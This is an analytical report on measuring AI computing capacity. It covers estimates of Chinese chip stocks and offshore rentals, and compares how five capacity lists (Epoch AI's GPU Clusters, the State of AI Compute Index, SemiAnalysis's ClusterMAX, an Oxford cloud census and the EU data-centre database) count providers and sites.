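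Measuring in H100e also understates how useful the official chips are. H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, account for about 220,000 H100e, more than half of the official total. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for them, or $82,000 per H100e, compared with $13,000–17,000 per H100e for a Blackwell. These customers had few alternatives, but the H20's fast memory also suits inference.

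At the end of 2025, China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal purchases and its own production, including Huawei's chips. Smuggled chips would make up 19% of the country's total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end.

### Aolani's 36,000 chips

A provider can have fewer chips than a reported rental plan calls for without any chips having gone missing. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to rent 36,000 GB200s from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia, but Aolani's own figures imply that it had only about 26,000 GPUs in September 2026, before an expansion to over 48,000.

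The 36,000 GPUs were only planned, and Aolani may never have received that many. The 10,000 GPUs left after subtracting one number from the other, as with Megaspeed, may therefore not be missing. The 36,000 figure equals exactly 500 racks of 72 GPUs, which suggests that it came from an order or a design rather than a count. It can't refer to superchips, because 36,000 of those would contain 72,000 GPUs, more than Aolani expects to have even after the expansion.

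The plan could still be carried out in full, since 48,000 GPUs would be enough for ByteDance's 36,000 and another 12,000 for other customers. State of AI Report was right to remove the 36,000 from its charts of existing chips, but the figure may still be a good estimate of how many ByteDance intends to rent. The rental now depends partly on US licences, because the planned cluster is about 120 times the new threshold.

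The Megaspeed figures are stronger evidence of a real discrepancy because they compare imports, rather than a plan, with an inventory.

### Data from inside China

Public data on Chinese data centres are harder to check. Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters anonymises the Chinese entries and rounds their figures. If the rounding is to one significant figure, a cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have between 9,500 and nearly 15,000. The missing names are a bigger problem, because outsiders can't match an entry to a satellite image or a company, or tell whether two entries describe the same cluster. The data can be used to estimate a rough national total, but not to rank providers.

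Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites with a detailed public estimate. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and the same cooling model as at Abilene. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers, and estimated that the four remaining buildings had 286 MW of IT power. Three appeared to be running, based on signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours that indicated moving fans. The fourth was due to start by December 2026.

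Nobody has published a chip count for the site, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, counting each 910C as about 0.76 H100e.

The power figures don't quite match. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW as running in the first three buildings, which leaves 116 MW for the fourth, about twice the average of the others. But the buildings look nearly identical, and an even split would put 214 MW in the first three. The fourth may have more cooling equipment, or the database may use a lower power estimate than the article.

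Horinger is far smaller than the largest US sites. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger's capacity were at the top of its interval. Horinger's rank within China is much less certain. Cottier and Bye think two other sites probably match or slightly exceed it, and the three could easily be in any order.

### Comparing Chinese and other providers

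Power is particularly misleading here because it makes providers that use Huawei chips look larger than they are. Horinger has 21% of Stargate Abilene's IT power but only 8% of its H100e, since Huawei's chips do much less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells.

By contrast, leaving out offshore rental understates the computing capacity available to Chinese customers. The 36,000 GPUs that ByteDance reportedly planned to rent from Aolani would amount to 91,000 H100e, more than the estimate for the whole of Horinger. Because they would be in Malaysia and owned by Aolani, they would not appear in a list of Chinese sites or Chinese owners.

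| Field | Megaspeed | Aolani | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of record | November 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Chips bought or planned | At least 136,000 | Over 48,000 | Unknown |
| Chips in place | About 86,000 catalogued | About 26,000, inferred | About 113,000, estimated |
| H100e in place | 86,000–218,000 | 66,000 if all are Blackwells | 36,000–141,000 |
| User | Unknown | ByteDance (reported plan) | Unknown |

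The mix of Megaspeed's 86,000 GPUs isn't public, so its range runs from the capacity of all Hoppers to that of all Blackwells. Megaspeed could be barely larger than Aolani or more than three times its size, even without counting the other 50,000 GPUs, which haven't been found. Using the import figure would also risk counting chips twice, because any smuggled chips already appear in Epoch AI's estimate for China.

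Uncertainty matters less when comparing national totals. China had 1.5 to 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting legal, domestic and smuggled chips, while Google alone owned about 5 million. Even at the top of that range, Chinese companies would have needed to rent another 2.2 million H100e abroad to match Google, equal to the capacity of 18 providers as large as Aolani plans to be.

There is no similar margin for comparing individual Chinese providers. Epoch AI treats Chinese customers as a group when it assigns official Nvidia sales, smuggled chips and Huawei's sales, and it doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with the official customers. Alibaba or ByteDance could own a large share of the smuggled chips or none of them, so ranking either company against CoreWeave or Oracle would be mostly guesswork.

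## Five lists of AI computing capacity: what each counts

Five lists cover many cloud providers or sites. Each counts something different, so a provider can lead one list and be missing from another. Epoch AI's GPU Clusters lists installations of AI chips around the world. The Compute Index in the State of AI Report charts Nvidia GPUs by owner. SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX rates GPU clouds. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute published a census of public cloud regions in 2025. The European Union runs a database to which data centres must report by law.

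| List | Unit | What gets in | Main sources | Latest data | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters | Cluster on one campus | At least 1% of the leading system's speed | Web searches, announcements, supercomputer rankings | March 2026 | 80–90% of world capacity |
| Compute Index | Nvidia GPU | A disclosed or estimated count | Filings, company statements | October 2026 | Hyperscalers' fleets, other makers' chips |
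| ClusterMAX | Cloud provider | A GPU cloud that SemiAnalysis has reviewed | Tests, customer interviews | April 2026 | Capacity |
| Oxford census | Cloud region | AI chips on offer from one of nine providers | Providers' websites | End of 2024 | Neoclouds, number of chips |
| EU database | Data centre | At least 500 kW of IT power | Operators' reports | Yearly | Chips, names of sites |

### GPU Clusters

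*Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes how researchers built this dataset, which was then called AI Supercomputers. They searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from over 20,000 web pages, and checked the resulting 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They also took systems from Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. They used 470 of the 825 entries in their analysis and excluded the rest as too small, only planned, doubtful, possible duplicates or possibly spread over several campuses.

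A cluster qualified if its chips were on one campus and it had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading system when it started operating. The threshold therefore rises over time. In March 2025 it was 2,000 H100e. In October 2026 the Compute Index listed 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2, or about 1.39 million H100e, so a new cluster would have needed 13,900 H100e. Nscale's 4,608 GPUs in Iceland would not have met that threshold.

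The one-campus rule works against cloud companies that describe their capacity vaguely. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 without making clear whether each was on a single campus, so the researchers left them out. Their comparison by company shows none of the 200,000 H100s that Amazon had reportedly acquired in 2024. (The paper's summary gives Amazon's coverage as 10%, which contradicts the comparison.)

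To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers compared the dataset with outside figures:

| Outside figure | Found in the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6–13.1 million AI chips produced | 1.2 million | 9–13% |
| 2.1–2.5 million chips owned by eight large companies | 340,000 | 14–16% |
| All 16-bit computing in China, as estimated by the research firm IDC | | 10–20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest training runs | About half | About 50% |

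The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. The last row is much higher because the largest training runs attract publicity and some systems are in the dataset only through reports about those runs.

The list's coverage was uneven as well as low, which made it less useful for comparing providers. A list with 15% of every company's chips would still rank the companies correctly, but this one had 43% of Meta's H100s and under 5% of Google's. It therefore counted 149,000 H100s for Meta and 8,000 for Google, a ratio of about 19 to 1, while the outside figures of 350,000 and 170,000 give a ratio of about 2 to 1. The researchers decided not to analyse individual companies for this reason.

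The outside figures have problems too. For CoreWeave, the paper compares 57,000 GPUs in the dataset with a public figure of 175,000, but gives the coverage as 22.8% instead of 33%. The 22.8% probably comes from dividing by CoreWeave's whole fleet of 250,000.

Comparisons between countries are more robust, though they depend on the number format. The US systems in the dataset had 4.8 times the computing performance of the Chinese ones at 16-bit precision, and 7.7 times when measured in H100e, in which chips without an 8-bit mode score lower.

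### Power estimates and the 0.97 correlation

For 15% of the systems, the power figure comes from the owner. The researchers calculated the rest:

peak power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The multiplier of 2.03 accounts for processors, switches, storage and other equipment, and comes from Nvidia's specifications for an H100 server. With the paper's PUE of 1.10, the power estimate for an H100 in 2025 is 700 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 1,563 W. Without the PUE, it is 1,421 W, within 3% of the 1,454 W that Epoch AI now uses for IT power.

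The multiplier is less accurate for other chips. It gives 2,436 W of IT power for a B200, while Epoch AI's newer method gives about 2,090 W, so the multiplier would overestimate the power of a Blackwell site by about 17%. The paper acknowledges that a separate multiplier for each chip would be better. The paper's PUE of 1.10 is also low for peak power, for which Epoch AI now assumes 1.2 to 1.4.

The researchers compared the owner's figure with the calculated one wherever both were available, and found a correlation of 0.97. The two therefore rise and fall together across sites, but they aren't necessarily equal. If owners reported 10, 50 and 300 MW for three sites and the formula gave 20, 100 and 600 MW, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every estimate was double the reported figure.

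The correlation also doesn't show how much of the world's capacity the dataset covers. A site that the researchers never found has no reported or calculated figure, so it can't affect the result. The correlation could be 0.97 whether the dataset held 15% of the world's capacity or all of it. Only a comparison with an outside total, such as chip production, can show how much is missing.

The owners' figures are an unreliable standard. Some include cooling, while others cover only the computers. For figures taken from Top500, the researchers multiplied the average power during a benchmark by 1.5 to approximate the peak. Owners who publish power figures may also differ from those who don't.

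GPU Clusters is now useful mainly as a historical record. Epoch AI last updated it on 13 March 2026 and has since marked it as deprecated, directing readers to its satellite-based database. The documentation, Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), describes the download file as refreshed daily, so users could wrongly assume the entries are current.

### The State of AI Compute Index

State of AI Report's Compute Index is more recent, with data up to 1 October 2026. It charts GPUs by owner or operator and keeps renters separate, so OpenAI has no bar for the GPUs it rents at Abilene. It splits GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, and counts individual GPUs rather than superchips. If the source for an entry doesn't disclose a number, the index doesn't supply one.

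The index leaves out undisclosed GPU counts rather than guessing them, which makes the most secretive companies look small. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out Blackwells without disclosing how many they have. In the index, Microsoft's published clusters add up to about 23,000 GPUs, while SpaceX has 780,000, or 34 times as many. But Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Microsoft owned at least four times as much Nvidia capacity as SpaceX's AI unit. SpaceX has grown quickly since then, but hardly enough to explain the difference between the two sources.

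The index's overall coverage is also low. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) listed about 461,000 Hoppers and 120,000 Blackwells in operation in July, or roughly 765,000 H100e. That is 6% of what Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The share of sales through July was lower, because Nvidia kept selling chips in the first half of 2026.

A single entry can change these totals greatly. In July the index listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, all still being installed. In October it listed 550,000 as deployed there, more than five times July's total for all GB200 and GB300 systems in the world. The October figure comes from an X post by Elon Musk. It is at least consistent with the site's power, since that many GPUs would need about 1,220 MW and Epoch AI lists 1,246 MW of IT power.

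An entry's status can also move backwards. In July, Air Street Press reported that a 13,800-GPU cluster in France owned by Mistral, an AI developer, had gone from "installing" to "live". By October the index listed it as "installing" again because nobody had confirmed that it was operating. The cluster had made up 14% of the GB200 and GB300 GPUs that the index counted as deployed in July.

The announced category is best left out of any comparison. In July it included 1.66 million GB200s and GB300s, more than a third of which came from HUMAIN's largely unlicensed purchase plan.

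The GPU charts also exclude chips made for the Chinese market and all chips not made by Nvidia. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, has 70 MW of AMD MI300X chips in Buffalo, New York. The index omits these chips. At about 1.5 kW each, there could be some 46,000 of them, nearly as many as in Meta's entry in the Hopper chart.

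A separate chart shows how many gigawatts OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted. By October it listed nearly 29 GW for OpenAI and just over 13 GW for Anthropic, up from 26 and 6 GW in July. Most of these figures are upper limits, and the chart covers only deals that the companies disclosed in gigawatts. Anthropic's total includes more than 300 MW at Colossus 1, whose GPUs are also counted under SpaceX in the Hopper and Grace-Blackwell charts.

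### ClusterMAX

ClusterMAX is useful for choosing a provider but not for measuring its computing capacity. In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 providers on ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easy a cluster is to set up, expand and leave), orchestration, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Size counts only under availability, which includes a provider's total GPUs and its experience with large clusters. The ratings are relative, so a provider can drop a tier without getting worse.

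SemiAnalysis's evidence comes from a test lasting about five days and interviews with over 140 customers. Some of the tests are very simple, such as timing the installation of PyTorch, a standard AI software library. This took 3.2 seconds at the best providers, 8.5 at the median and 41.2 at one in the Bronze tier. A provider that is slow at this probably has other problems with its network or storage. SemiAnalysis sent providers the criteria in advance, and some of them hurried to install missing software, so the results may be better than an ordinary customer would have got a month earlier.

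According to SemiAnalysis, the 84 rated providers accounted for 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 it tracked would then share the remaining 5%, so the number of providers is a poor guide to capacity.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* places one provider, CoreWeave, in the top tier, Platinum. Another five are Gold, 12 are Silver and 19 are Bronze. The remaining 47 got no recommendation. Some of them failed a basic requirement, while others are "Unavailable", which can mean that they haven't launched, serve only secure government customers or have sold all their capacity. The group without a recommendation could therefore include both a large cloud that is full and one with serious security flaws.

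A newer edition, ClusterMAX 2.1, came out in April 2026. It added a few providers, including Core42 and Vietnam's FPT Smart Cloud, without re-testing the rest. FPT's cluster was well configured, but testers could see other customers' machines on its network, a fault that a chip count would not reveal. In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* still listed the next full edition as "coming soon".

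Service quality affects how much useful work a chip does. Nanos and colleagues model a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, assuming one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours at a Gold provider and one per 15,000 at a Silver neocloud. That means a failure about every 12 hours at the Gold provider and every 7 hours at the Silver one. With many small jobs, the lost work adds less than 1% to the cost at either provider. For large training jobs, they estimate that the total cost is 5–15% lower at a Gold provider than at a Silver one with the same GPU price. These differences matter to a customer, but they are much smaller than the errors in the chip counts above.

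SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in the companies it rates. Its website advertises consulting and due diligence on "silicon, clusters, and clouds", and AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* names cloud providers, chipmakers and investors among its customers. The first edition of the ratings, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), stated that no client's payments were related to specific ratings. That rules out selling a tier, but a firm may still be reluctant to offend its customers. However, SemiAnalysis declined to recommend more than half of the providers it rated, which doesn't look like an attempt to please them.

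Nanos and colleagues' own argument for the ratings' influence is weaker. They cite the nearly $400 billion of contracted revenue that the highest-rated clouds had booked since the first edition. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle, which is rated Gold, could account for three-quarters of that total if it is included, and OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen Oracle because of a five-day test.

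SemiAnalysis sells the capacity data that ClusterMAX lacks. It advertises a model of more than 6,500 data centre structures, listing the power and end customer of each. Outsiders can't check the model against public lists without paying for it.

### The Oxford census

The Oxford researchers recorded which cloud regions offer AI chips. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider sells as one location. The researchers covered nine companies: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. In June 2025, the New York Times reported their total as 132 AI computing hubs in 32 countries. US companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

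The researchers used the providers' own websites, so they didn't need survey responses. But the websites show only which chips customers can order in each region, not how many there are. A region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with 100,000, so the US companies' two-thirds share of the hubs doesn't mean they have two-thirds of the capacity.

The chip type does allow a rough grading of countries. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a scheme in which a "Compute North" has enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI capacity. The idea comes from an earlier paper by the same Oxford team.

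The choice of providers limits the census more than the choice of unit does. The census leaves out Oracle and every neocloud, so a country whose only AI cloud belonged to a neocloud would count as a desert. Armenia might be an example. According to State of AI Report, Firebird has run 6,144 B200s there since August 2026.

### Reporting required by law

The EU instead requires operators to report. Under rules adopted in 2024, a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report its energy use, floor area, water use and other measures each year. About 240 Blackwell GPUs or 340 H100s would reach this threshold. The threshold for GPU Clusters in March 2025 was higher, at 2,000 H100e, which would need about 2.9 MW if they were H100s.

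In principle, the database could therefore include nearly every AI site in the EU, but it has three drawbacks for comparing cloud providers. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they have, so a site full of ordinary web servers looks much like one full of GPUs. Figures for individual sites are confidential, and only totals for each country and the EU are public. Many operators also failed to report in the first round, in 2024.

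The United States nearly adopted a reporting requirement specifically for AI clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. The department proposed a rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the department never finalized the rule.

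The order's threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, but it didn't specify a number format. At the H100's 8-bit rating, that is about 50,500 H100s:

10²⁰ ÷ 1,979 trillion = 50,500

The number of H100s a company could own before having to report depended on how one read the order. It would be about 101,000 at the chip's 16-bit rating, but only 25,300 using the 8-bit figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes sparsity. The 8-bit threshold would have been about 20,000 Blackwells, or 42 MW of IT power, more than 80 times the EU's threshold.

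*Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest systems and the total size of their infrastructure. The main argument is that companies now own most AI computing, and governments know little about how much of it is in their own countries. Voluntary disclosure won't solve this, because a company may not want its rivals to know how much computing it has.

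Companies could object that such reports would reveal their plans to competitors or the location of valuable sites to attackers. Keeping the data confidential would address much of this concern, but then outside researchers would gain nothing. Publishing each provider's total a year late might be a workable compromise, because it would reveal little about future plans but still let researchers learn, for example, how many GPUs CoreWeave added in 2025.

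Any such duty would also have to specify whether the landlord, the chip owner or the operator reports. Otherwise, the totals would double-count capacity, as company announcements do.

### ABI Research's 832 MW

Market-research totals can be harder to use than any of these lists. ABI Research estimates that cloud providers of all types had 832 MW of capacity for AI-dedicated workloads in 2025 (Gergs, 2026, *Neoclouds Will Need to Partner with ISVs to Propel Enterprise AI Adoption*), but CoreWeave alone had more than 850 MW active at the end of that year.

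A difference in dates can't explain this. If the 832 MW is an average for the year, CoreWeave's average of about 520 MW would be 63% of it, leaving only about 310 MW for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and every other neocloud. OpenAI alone was renting about 1.9 GW by December.

The 832 MW figure is also unlikely to be a misprint. ABI Research forecasts 30,973 MW for 2035 and annual growth of 43.6%, which is the rate needed to reach that total from 832 MW.

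The same article also contradicts the figure by giving neoclouds alone 2.7 GW of active capacity in 2025. If both numbers are right, at least 69% of the neoclouds' active capacity was not for AI-dedicated workloads, which makes no sense for companies that sell almost nothing but AI computing. The 2.7 GW figure is much more believable and would make CoreWeave about 31% of the neocloud total. However, Gergs forecasts that neoclouds' active capacity will grow by 46.3% a year through 2035, while growth from 2.7 GW to the forecast 47.4 GW would be only 33% a year.

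ABI Research probably uses "AI-dedicated" in a narrow sense, perhaps for a particular kind of business workload. Without the definition, dividing another company's megawatts by the 832 MW is not a reliable way to calculate its market share, and for CoreWeave it would give 102%.

### CoreWeave and Abilene in different lists

CoreWeave shows how far a provider's entry depends on a list's rules:

| List | CoreWeave's entry | Rule responsible |
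|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters, early 2025 | 57,000 GPUs | Only clusters that researchers could find and place on one campus |
| Compute Index, October 2026 | 50,192 GPUs | Only clusters with a known count |
| ClusterMAX 2.0 | The only Platinum provider | Rates service, not size |
| Oxford census | None | Not one of the nine providers |
| EU database | Not visible | No figures for named sites |

CoreWeave's GPU fleet probably more than tripled between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but the Compute Index counts 12% fewer CoreWeave GPUs than the earlier GPU Clusters. GPU Clusters included about 23% of the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave reported for the end of 2024. The Compute Index included under 6% of the roughly 900,000 implied by the company's active power in September 2026.

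The index's figure combines a cluster of 42,000 H200s with another of 8,192 GB300s. CoreWeave used the GB300s for a published benchmark, without which the index might show no CoreWeave Blackwells. The two lists also aren't independent, because the index cites Epoch AI as a source for the 42,000 H200s. The same cluster is probably most of the 57,000 in GPU Clusters. If two lists agree about a site, it is worth checking whether one list's number came from the other.

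The lists disagree about Stargate Abilene because they classify its stage of completion differently. The Compute Index counts the 131,000 delivered GPUs as "installing" and none as "deployed", while Epoch AI's satellite-based database treats the whole campus, with room for about 400,000 GPUs, as running. The index also gives a target of 450,000 GPUs. If these were B200s, they would need about 940 MW of IT power, more than the 824 MW that Epoch AI estimates for all eight buildings.
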